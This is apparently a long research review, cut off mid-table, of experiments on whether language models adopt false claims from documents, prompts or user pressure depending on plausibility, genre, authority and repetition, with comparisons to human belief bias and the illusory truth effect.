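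Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. As a first check, Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the internal states of two small models as they generated text. One model normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". When the researchers steered it toward impossible events, its continuations included "video game" and "snake". The method did not always work, but the results suggest that these directions affect what the models write.

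Even a perfect judge of plausibility would miss a typical falsehood. The directions separate events that could happen from events that could not, and staff could test fire alarms every month. So the false line in the building manager's file would get a good score, and a human reader might overlook it for the same reason.

### When plausibility depends on grammar

Plausibility should sometimes affect how a reader interprets a sentence, as well as predictions of the next word, but people can rely on it too much. They usually understand "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to mean that we should treat even minor injuries. It literally means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial, but people replace this with the more sensible message they expect.

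*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested this sentence and two other kinds of illusion on four older models, including GPT-3. It checked whether the models gave the illusion sentences higher probabilities than similar sentences that people reject. No model consistently showed the human pattern, but none reliably read the sentences literally either. The models came closest to people on an illusion that depends mainly on grammar, and matched them less closely on the two that depend more on meaning.

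*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested a more ordinary use of plausibility with ambiguous Turkish sentences. One says that the bodyguard of the fashion model who ran away from reporters was very strong. Either person could have run away, but it was more likely the fashion model. In half of the 40 sentences, plausibility favoured the person mentioned first in the English word order, and in the other half it favoured the person mentioned second, as in this example.

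The 86 Turkish speakers in the analysis chose the first person 65.2 percent of the time when that was the more plausible reading and 26.3 percent when it was not, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. For three language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two short continuations, each fitting only one reading. A small Turkish version of GPT-2 did not shift. A small DeepSeek model adapted to Turkish shifted by 10 points in the right direction, and Qwen3, a much larger multilingual model, shifted by 20 points in the wrong direction.

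These results are too limited to support the paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", as a general claim. DeepSeek's shift of 10 points amounts to two sentences out of 20, and with so few, the margin of error is about 30 points either way. Its true shift could therefore be as large as the human one. The Qwen3 result comes from only 20 sentences in total, and the study left out the strongest models for Turkish.

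The people and the models also did different tasks. People answered a direct question about who had done what, while the models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to continuations. Those probabilities can depend on wording and word frequency as well as on how a model has interpreted the sentence. Still, the results suggest that plausibility has less effect on probabilities when relatedness can't help. "Ran away from reporters" contains the same words whoever did the running, so a model has to connect the action to the right person before it can use its knowledge of celebrities and bodyguards.

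## Is a false statement in a document adopted more readily the closer it is to what the model expects?

Language models are less likely to repeat a false answer from a document the further that answer is from the true one. The best evidence is a 2024 experiment, because it altered documents by set amounts, while the questions about politicians at party conferences had only two levels, likely and unlikely. Newer models resist implausible falsehoods better than plausible ones, but prompt instructions can affect their answers more than plausibility does.

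### Altering a document by set amounts

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models on 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Each question came with a web page extract that contained the answer. One question asked for the Olympic record in the men's 100 metres, and another for a basketball player's score in a particular final.

The researchers first asked the model each question without the document, to find out what it would answer from its parametric knowledge. They then repeated the question with the correct document, and again with versions in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one. This imitates chatbots that search for documents and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

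The false values for dosages, news and sports records ranged from one tenth to ten times the true value. The researchers moved dates by up to 100 years in either direction and changed names and places to three different degrees. "Bob Green", for example, could become the similar "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface".

### One dosage in five versions

One question is about the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for adults with agitation or aggression related to psychiatric disorders. The correct document gives 30 mg, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document.

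| Dose in the document | Compared with the true 30 mg | Compared with the model's 20 mg | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 times | 0.15 times | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 times | 0.6 times | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | the same | 1.5 times | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 times | 15 times | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the correct document, but it also adopted the false 45 mg when a document stated it. When a document stated 300 mg, the model rejected that figure and returned to its original wrong answer of 20 mg.

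These choices fit distance from the truth better than distance from the model's own answer. GPT-4o adopted 45 mg, more than twice its own answer, but rejected 12 mg, which is closer to it. It may matter whether the false figure is above or below the model's answer. Training data in which patients take 20 mg would be good evidence against a maximum of 12 mg, but weaker evidence against a maximum of 45 mg.

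### How often the false document won

For their main results, Wu and colleagues used only cases where either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both. This excludes the altered olanzapine documents, because GPT-4o's own answer was wrong too. All six models are now old, so the rates below don't necessarily describe current models.

| Model | Followed a false document over its own correct answer | Kept its own correct answer | Kept its own wrong answer over a correct document |
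|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

Claude Opus and GPT-4o each followed about 90 percent of the correct documents, but Opus followed half as many false ones as GPT-4o. If Opus were just more suspicious of documents in general, it would also have followed fewer correct ones. If following a correct document counts as a hit and following a false one as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.8 for Opus and 1.0 for GPT-4o. These values are rough because the hits and false alarms come from different questions.

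In a separate run, adding four more documents on similar subjects cut GPT-4o's rate of following the false one from 58 to 38 percent. It still followed 87 percent of correct documents. Claude Opus's rate of following false documents fell less, while its rate of following correct ones fell more, from 90 to 78 percent.

### Distance and confidence

Wu and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a document's altered answer less often as the size of the alteration increased. Models that did better overall adopted even the smallest alterations less often, and their adoption rate fell more steeply as the alterations grew. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus adopted false answers 30 percent less than GPT-4o.

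In all six domains, models also followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer the model gave without a document. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was between 1 and 4.5 points less likely to switch to the document's answer. The effect was stronger for dates than for news, where GPT-4o knew only 9 percent of the answers.

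Both results fit the log-odds account, in which a far-fetched claim starts with low odds and needs more support. But the experiment did not measure how typical each false answer was.

### What else changes with distance

Two false answers can be equally far from the truth without being equally plausible. The Olympic record for the men's 100 metres is 9.63 seconds. A time 20 percent slower, about 11.6 seconds, would be slow for a record but is humanly possible, while a time 20 percent faster, 7.7 seconds, is not. Similarly, moving a recent date forward by a century puts it in the future, so a model could reject it as impossible without knowing which dates are typical.

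It is also unclear whether the falling lines show distance from the model's own answer or from the correct answer, because Wu and colleagues describe it once each way. The two distances are the same when the model is right, but they can differ, as in the olanzapine question.

The comical names differ from the slight changes in several ways at once. They are invented, sound like jokes, and often resemble the real name. When a document gave a tennis player's name as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", GPT-4o correctly answered "Sandy Gumulya", though it had named a different player without the document. So it used the distorted name to find the real one, rather than rejecting the document in favour of its own knowledge. Bartlett's students similarly turned odd details into familiar ones.

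A large alteration may also clash with the rest of the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Jeripity Venkata argues that replacing a single name in a passage can leave other details that reveal the change. A model could then detect the contradiction without any knowledge of the subject.

Finally, a model that repeats a false document may be doing what the user asked. The standard prompt in ClashEval told models to use the retrieved text to answer the question. When told instead to use reasonable judgment, GPT-4 followed documents less often, and its confidence in its own answer had a bigger effect. The original experiment therefore found a graded effect of distance, but typicality is only one of several possible causes.

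### Choosing the more probable answer

If confidence predicts when models resist a false document, it might also help them choose the right answer. Wu and colleagues tried this by comparing the average token probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, and keeping the more probable answer.

Models tend to give very high probabilities to answers they take from a document. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the document's answer 0.95. The simple method picks the document's answer because its probability is higher. But 0.95 may be low for an answer from a document, and 0.80 may be high for one the model gives without a document. A calibrated version ranks each probability among others of the same kind and keeps the answer with the higher rank.

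The calibrated version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, on a measure that gives equal weight to cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was right. GPT-4o followed a false document over its correct answer in about 21 percent of cases, down from 61 percent. But it also kept a wrong answer over a correct document in 17 percent of cases, up from 4 percent.

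The correction does not work for every model. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, reran ClashEval and scored models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The correction raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, from −53.9 to −47.7, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from −40.2 to −55.9. (The scores are negative because 89 percent of the documents were false.)

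One likely reason is that a false document can make a model confident. According to *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), models were less uncertain about the wrong answers they gave after misleading text than about the right answers they gave without it.

Pham and Tran also argue that no fixed rule for choosing between a document and a model's own answer can suit every setting. When the two disagree, at most one is right, and the prior odds depend on how often each is right in such conflicts. If a company's documents are right in 80 percent of conflicts and the model in 10 percent, the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the document. A strange-looking figure that is four times as likely when the model is right as when the document is right would reduce those odds to 2 to 1. If documents from an unreliable website are right in 30 percent of conflicts and the model in 60 percent,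 the same figure would leave odds of 8 to 1 against the document. The model should therefore adopt the figure in the first setting and reject it in the second, but it can't tell from the figure alone which setting it is in.

### Famous facts and the wording of the task

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. When a single false sentence came before the question, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4 percent of the time and Claude 99.1 percent. At rates this high, plausibility and confidence can have almost no effect.

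The models were less likely to adopt the false statement when they had answered the question first and then read that a new source disagreed. They also kept to famous facts more than obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page visits. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, the prompt instructed the models to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

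| Model | Switched to the false answer: obscure facts | Switched: famous facts | Gave the false answer when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. GPT-5.5 and Claude could resist most of these falsehoods but didn't by default. A high adoption rate doesn't mean that a model has lost the correct answer or would judge the document true.

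The experiment did not vary how plausible the false answers were. It drew each one at random from the right category, so some were absurd, such as a director who died in 1954 for the television series *Breaking Bad*. Not every switch to a false answer replaced a correct one, because GPT-5.5 had answered only 62 percent of the questions correctly on its own.

Models don't always resist a false statement better when it contradicts a well-known fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. In addition, 17 of the models gave the correct capital clearly more often for countries that people write about more. But this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, perhaps because they had learned even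 the rarer facts well.

Changing only the wording of the question shifted how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital by 95 percentage points. A single prompt can therefore make a model seem either resistant to false statements or prone to adopting them. All 31 models also gave the false answer a higher probability when it appeared in a coherent passage than in a single sentence, so a document's style matters as well as its content.

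Whether a fact can change may matter too. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), Augenstein reports that altered documents more easily overrode models' knowledge of facts that never change than of facts that do. This is surprising if one expects models to know permanent facts best. Jeripity Venkata used how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry as the measure and found no such effect, but most of those questions were about stable facts.

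### Plausible and implausible passages in newer models

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied plausibility directly. They chose questions on which sources disagree and a model consistently favoured one answer, then gave the model a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder had caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

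In one task, the prompt told models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time after an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent after an implausible contradiction and 33.7 percent after a plausible one. All five smaller open models showed the same order. Qwen2.5-14B's figures were 76.7, 48.4 and 25.7 percent.

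This is good evidence that newer models still adopt plausible claims more readily, even when prompted not to. But the two kinds of passage differed in more than plausibility. The plausible passages came from real sources that supported another answer. Some of those answers may have been true, and they may have appeared in the model's training data. GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages, with instructions to remove any explanations.

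*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) sorted wrong answers into three groups by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand, though the wrong answers came from a user rather than a document. The user pressed for the wrong answer, and a later prompt tried to reset the conversation. Models then gave the wrong answer 23.3 percent of the time in the least probable group, 39.7 percent in the middle group and 60.5 percent in the most probable group.

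Part of that rise across the groups existed before the user applied any pressure, because models already gave the top group's answers an average probability of 0.30. The pressure raised the average probability by 23 percentage points in the lowest group, 38 in the middle group and 30 in the top group, so its effect was largest in the middle. This pattern also doesn't fit the simplest Bayesian account, in which the user's insistence counts as the same evidence each time. Evidence just strong enough to produce the top group's increase would have raised the lowest group's average from 0.0001 to less than 0.001, but it rose to 0.23. These averages hide a lot of variation between questions, but in this case implausibility protected models less than Bayes' rule would suggest.

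Models may also warn about plausible falsehoods less often. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared several sets of questions and found that models were misled most, and pointed out a conflict least often, on the psychology set. The paper attributes this to how plausible the false answers were, although the sets may differ in other ways. Models that pointed out a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer.

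A model sometimes repeats a claim even as it flags the claim as odd. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), the older Qwen2.5-14B read altered passages about the television series *Jersey Shore*, wrote that its last season aired in 2029, and then added that the dates seemed unusually high. Among the answers with such warnings, 20 percent involved a year the researchers had capped at 2029, compared with 15.8 percent of all cases. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment offers little evidence that stranger dates drew more warnings.

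The graded pattern holds in newer models as far as anyone has tested it, but the tests are coarser than the original. In the rerun by Pham and Tran, Qwen3.5-35B answered 92 percent of the questions that came with a false document, and 89 percent of those answers were wrong. Many were questions it could not have answered correctly anyway, since 73 percent of its answers without a document were also wrong. The paper does not break the results down by the size of the alteration. Doing so, and counting only questions the model gets right without a document, would show whether adoption still falls as alterations get larger, as it did in 2024.

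### Rejecting a document that is right

A model that tends to reject surprising claims will sometimes reject true ones. In ClashEval, models kept their own wrong answer over a correct document only 4 to 7 percent of the time. But those rates are averages over all correct documents, and models may have rejected the most surprising ones more often.

News is a harder test, because a model can't know about events after its training. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) asked models whether news articles were fabricated. They flagged 92 to 100 percent of the fabricated articles, but also 20 to 68 percent of the genuine ones. When asked to make a forecast from the articles, the models didn't check on their own whether the articles were fabricated.

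Models can also fail to follow a document when the user wants them to. In another task, Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with it. The five smaller models shared no clear preference, and two of them followed implausible passages more often than plausible ones.

Whether a fact is true makes little difference when a model only has to put data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and had another model rate how faithful their write-ups were. Ratings for false facts were only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different rating model, the gap was three to four times larger but still small.

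Augenstein adds that experiments with artificial documents exaggerate how often models reject what they read. The documents that search systems retrieve rarely conflict with a model's knowledge.

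## Does sounding right for the genre help a false claim pass?

When experiments keep a false claim the same and vary its style, the effect of style on whether language models accept it depends heavily on the task. In a 2026 study, models accepted invented advice in hospital notes about five times as often as health myths from Reddit. The notes and posts contained different false claims, so this difference isn't strong evidence that a falsehood passes more easily when it sounds right for a respected genre.

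### Hospital notes and Reddit myths

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They took real hospital discharge notes and had two doctors add one false recommendation to each. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Doctors also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 social media posts and wrote 300 short clinical cases containing false claims.

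*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports tests of 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. But the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a comment credited to *The Lancet*, also gives the larger figures.

The neutral prompt asked whether the text contained any medically incorrect information, so the study measured whether models judged the false claims true. It did not test whether a model would use those claims, for instance in a summary for the patient.

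With this prompt, models accepted about 32 percent of the false claims overall. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports acceptance rates of 46.1 percent for the discharge notes and 8.9 percent for the Reddit myths. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the rate for the notes at almost 47 percent. Acceptance was low for the invented cases, as it was for the Reddit myths.

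OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false claims, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B accepted about 64 percent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45 percent on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25 percent, though the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B did better than many larger models. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

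### Appeals to authority and popularity

Omar and colleagues also presented each claim with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these made models accept fewer false claims. When the prompt said that many people supported a claim, acceptance fell from about 32 percent to about 12 percent. Only two kinds raised acceptance overall: it was 35 percent when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and 34 percent when the prompt warned of serious consequences for ignoring the claim.

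These two increases are only three and two percentage points, though Science-Based Medicine at one point calls them dramatic. The wording of the questions could account for some of the change. In the examples Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, whereas the authority prompt asks whether it is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would flag more claims under the neutral prompt and accept more under the authority prompt.

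The effect of authority also depended on the type of text. An endorsement from a senior clinician raised acceptance for discharge notes and invented cases but made no material difference for Reddit myths.

Every text in the study contained a false claim, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't establish that appeals to popularity help models distinguish false claims from true ones. "Many people support this" may just make models more likely to flag whatever follows, including good advice.

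The fallacy-detection results show why such controls matter. The researchers separately asked models whether each prompt contained a logical fallacy. Every model flagged more than 80 percent of the explicit fallacies, but models also flagged up to 62 percent of the neutral prompts. A model that flagged 80 percent of the fallacies and 62 percent of the neutral prompts would have a d′ of only about 0.5, which means it could barely tell them apart.

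### Why the notes and the myths are hard to compare

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The study can't establish this because it had no correct claims for comparison and the false ones differed between sources. The doctors invented recommendations for the notes but took existing myths from Reddit, so Science-Based Medicine is wrong to describe the Reddit posts as the same claims in a casual style.

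The published examples suggest that the invented recommendations may have been more plausible than the Reddit myths. One recommendation advised patients to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests, which sounds like something a hospital might say. One of the myths involved rectal garlic, but several models still accepted it.

Models have repeated well-known myths even though they may have learned the rebuttals, which are also well known, in training. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the misconception is that you get arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful.

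Those models had learned mainly to predict text, in which myths are common. Developers have since put much more effort into training models to answer accurately. Models may therefore accept few Reddit myths because they recognise the myths, rather than because they discount Reddit's style. By contrast, nobody had published a rebuttal of the cold-milk recommendation as a hospital instruction, because the doctors had just made it up.

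The source of a discharge note is also a reason to believe it. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 in such notes is wrong, compared with half of the health claims on a forum. If a model's medical knowledge counts 20 to 1 against a particular claim, the odds that it is true are 99 to 20 in the note (about 83 percent) and 1 to 20 on the forum (about 5 percent). Accepting the claim in the note would be reasonable, although in this study it would always be a mistake.

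To separate these explanations, researchers could write the cold-milk advice, the garlic myth and some true recommendations each in two forms, as a line in a discharge note and as a Reddit post. Doctors who had not seen the models' answers would rate how plausible each claim was. The researchers would also vary the stated source independently of the style, with some formal paragraphs labeled as coming from Reddit and some chatty ones from a hospital.

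If genre matters, the same false claim should pass more often in the note. Comparing it with the true recommendations would then show whether the note only makes the model accept claims more readily or also makes it worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### The same claim in different styles

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a design close to this one. They had a Llama model write false passages and then rewrite each one in six styles, including an encyclopedia entry, a scientific reference, a news report and a blog. Other models read a passage and answered a multiple-choice question about it, which tested whether they used the falsehood.

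Formal styles were the most misleading for only some types of question. When a question depended on a single fact, such as where someone was born, the encyclopedia and scientific styles misled models more. When it required combining facts, such as finding where a film's director was born, news reports and confidently worded passages misled them more. The size of these differences is unclear because the researchers adjusted the results to make the styles easier to compare. Rewriting a passage to change its tone can also change its details.

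Peng and colleagues also asked models directly whether false passages were misinformation. For single facts that the models knew, Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter version flagged 73 percent, the 7-billion version 14 percent and the 14-billion version 69 percent. The 7-billion version was probably less inclined to answer "yes", rather than much less knowledgeable than the smallest model, but the score can't confirm this because it counts only false passages.

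The clearest evidence that sounding right matters comes from a test of statistical language. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace group chat in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers varied only how the one source that disagreed presented its estimate, and in some versions they gave it impossible statistics.

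For example, one source reported from a sample of 2,400 that the true figure was about 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03. The margin of error for such a sample should be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

which gives an interval from about 73.3 to 76.7 percent. The reported interval is almost 60 times too narrow. When asked to review this kind of claim on its own, every model identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time.

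In the group chat, models mostly ignored it. The table shows how often each model named the dissenting source as the most credible of the four, from lowest to highest.

| How the source presented its estimate | Named most credible |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | 7–36% |
| Suitable method, no statistics | 62–98% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 76–100% |
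| Jargon from the wrong field, with statistics | 26–78% |

Technical language had a large effect only when the method suited the subject, as one would expect if models respond to what is normal for the genre. A suitable method is a good reason to trust a source, so the error is overlooking numbers that contradict it.

Pradhan and Goley also argue that impossible statistics make a source more persuasive. When they measured how far models moved their own estimates, impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much influence as valid ones. The credibility ratings are less consistent. Two of the models chose the source clearly more often when it gave impossible statistics than when it gave none, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose it less often (84 percent of the time instead of 97).

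Sometimes a model noticed the problem and used the estimate anyway. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one source's interval was suspiciously tight, but still gave that source significant weight. Its final estimate was 52 to 55 percent, close to that source's 49 percent and far from the other sources' 82 percent.

### True accounts in the wrong style

If models favour what sounds right for a genre, they may also underuse true information that sounds wrong for it. *MedQA*, a collection of medical exam questions, describes patients in a clinician's voice. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 of these cases with the same facts, either in a clinical voice or in voices that reflected a patient's social or cultural background. Twelve open models were less accurate when the case was told in a patient's voice, even when the retelling included the original case word for word.

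The researchers generated the different voices with different settings, so they did not claim that style alone caused the drop. Having a model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case halved the gap. But the model also invented plausible details while rewriting, which are themselves schema-consistent errors.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, ran a similar test with news, asking four models whether real articles were fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9 percent of the entertainment articles fake, compared with 12.1 percent of the hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 17.5 and 7.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no clear difference between the genres.

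To test whether style was responsible, Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten as hard news. DeepSeek labelled 10 percent fake both before and after. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22 to 32 percent, but only nine answers changed, so this could be chance. A common theme in the models' explanations for a sample of their errors was that nobody can verify claims about celebrities' private lives. That judgement is about the subject, so rewriting the article in a sober style does not change it.

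### Authority without a change of style

Researchers can also test the effect of authority by changing only who endorses a claim. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered questions that came with someone's endorsement of a particular answer. For medical questions, the endorsers ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The more expert the endorser, the more often a wrong endorsement changed a model's answer, and the more confident the model became in its error. Models that reason at length before answering were swayed about as easily as other models.

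The tendency to follow experts lets their mistakes through, but it also makes models more accurate when the experts are right. A correct endorsement from a physician raised accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points, while one from a first-year student had almost no effect.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, also kept plausibility equal. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Neither version was false, so the study measured the influence of a source, not the acceptance of falsehoods. But it shows that a hospital's name could help a claim pass even if the claim were no more typical or better written.

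*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) includes true claims, which the hospital study lacked. Its benchmark pairs about 110,000 true and false claims with real or invented citations, and also presents each claim without a citation. Comparing these versions can show whether citations help models tell true claims from false ones or just make them agree more.

### Repetition

A claim can also seem true because people have seen it before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and later studies found it even for statements that contradicted what people already knew.

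The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to read, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Text colour can also produce this ease, and in 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people were more likely to judge statements true when the colour made them easy to read.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants run on GPT-3. They used 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". Participants rated some statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set that included some of the same statements. GPT-3 did not retain earlier prompts, so the researchers copied its first ratings into the second prompt.

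When the first rating had been about something other than truth, seeing a statement before raised its truth rating for both people and GPT-3. It did not raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness. The researchers summarised the change on the six-point scale as

new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5)

The offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 and −0.18. A statement that people would otherwise have rated 2 rose to about 2.5, while one rated 5 barely moved. GPT-3's ratings rose from 2 to about 2.8 and from 5 to about 5.3. The less true a statement seemed at first, the more its rating rose, perhaps partly because highly rated statements had less room to rise.

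### Higher truth ratings or higher ratings of everything?

GPT-3 is an old model, and the result does not carry over to all newer ones. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models on the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five short feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers wanted to distinguish illusory truth from mere exposure, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind.

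| Effect of repetition on ratings of… | Truth | Importance | Cheerfulness | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect. The conclusion about Qwen is sound, since its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. The evidence for Gemma is weaker than it looks, because its ratings of importance and cheerfulness also rose a good deal, and only about 0.3 points of the increase in its truth ratings was specific to truth. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

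The feeds may have affected ratings in ways other than repeating a statement. Models could comment on posts or share them, and a model that had shared a claim might then rate it as true because that rating was consistent with sharing it. The instruction to act as a social media user could also have led models to imitate human habits. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves.

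Repetition can outweigh a source's authority. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models switched to favouring the social media version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the answers by only about six points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

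### Is predictable text the model's version of easy reading?

A clearer text colour can make a sentence easier for people to read. For a language model, the closest equivalent to this fluency may be how predictable the words are. Repeated text is highly predictable because the model can copy it from earlier in the prompt. A routine line in a discharge note is predictable even the first time it appears, because the model saw many similar lines in training, so the line could have the same advantage as repeated text.

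The repetition experiments do not directly test whether predictable wording makes a claim seem true, because repeating a sentence makes both its wording and its claim familiar. Researchers could separate the two by showing a claim five times in the same words to one copy of a model, and five times in different words to another. Both copies would then rate how true the claim is in its original wording. If predictable wording does have this effect, the first copy should give the higher rating.

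## Does a believable conclusion make a bad argument look valid?

People accept a bad argument more often when they believe its conclusion, and language models that answer immediately tend to do the same. When models reason step by step before answering, the effect is much smaller and sometimes almost disappears.

An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each kind of conflict between validity and belief:

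- Valid, with an unbelievable conclusion: "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk."
- Invalid, with a believable conclusion: "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers."

If all mammals did walk, whales would have to walk too. The second argument is invalid even though all three of its sentences are true. Mice also need water, so the same reasoning would prove that mice are flowers.

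Arguments of this kind, with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, are called syllogisms. Roses are flowers, but someone who accepts the syllogism about them wrongly believes that the premises prove it. A content effect is a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable the conclusion is.

### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages written like news articles. They told the students to assume that everything in a passage was true and to say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. One passage contained the premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the students had to decide whether it followed that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't, because the premises could both be true even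 if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

A separate group had rated the conclusions on a seven-point scale. The believable ones averaged about 6 and the unbelievable ones about 3. Two more experiments, with 64 and 32 students, tested other explanations. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
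|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
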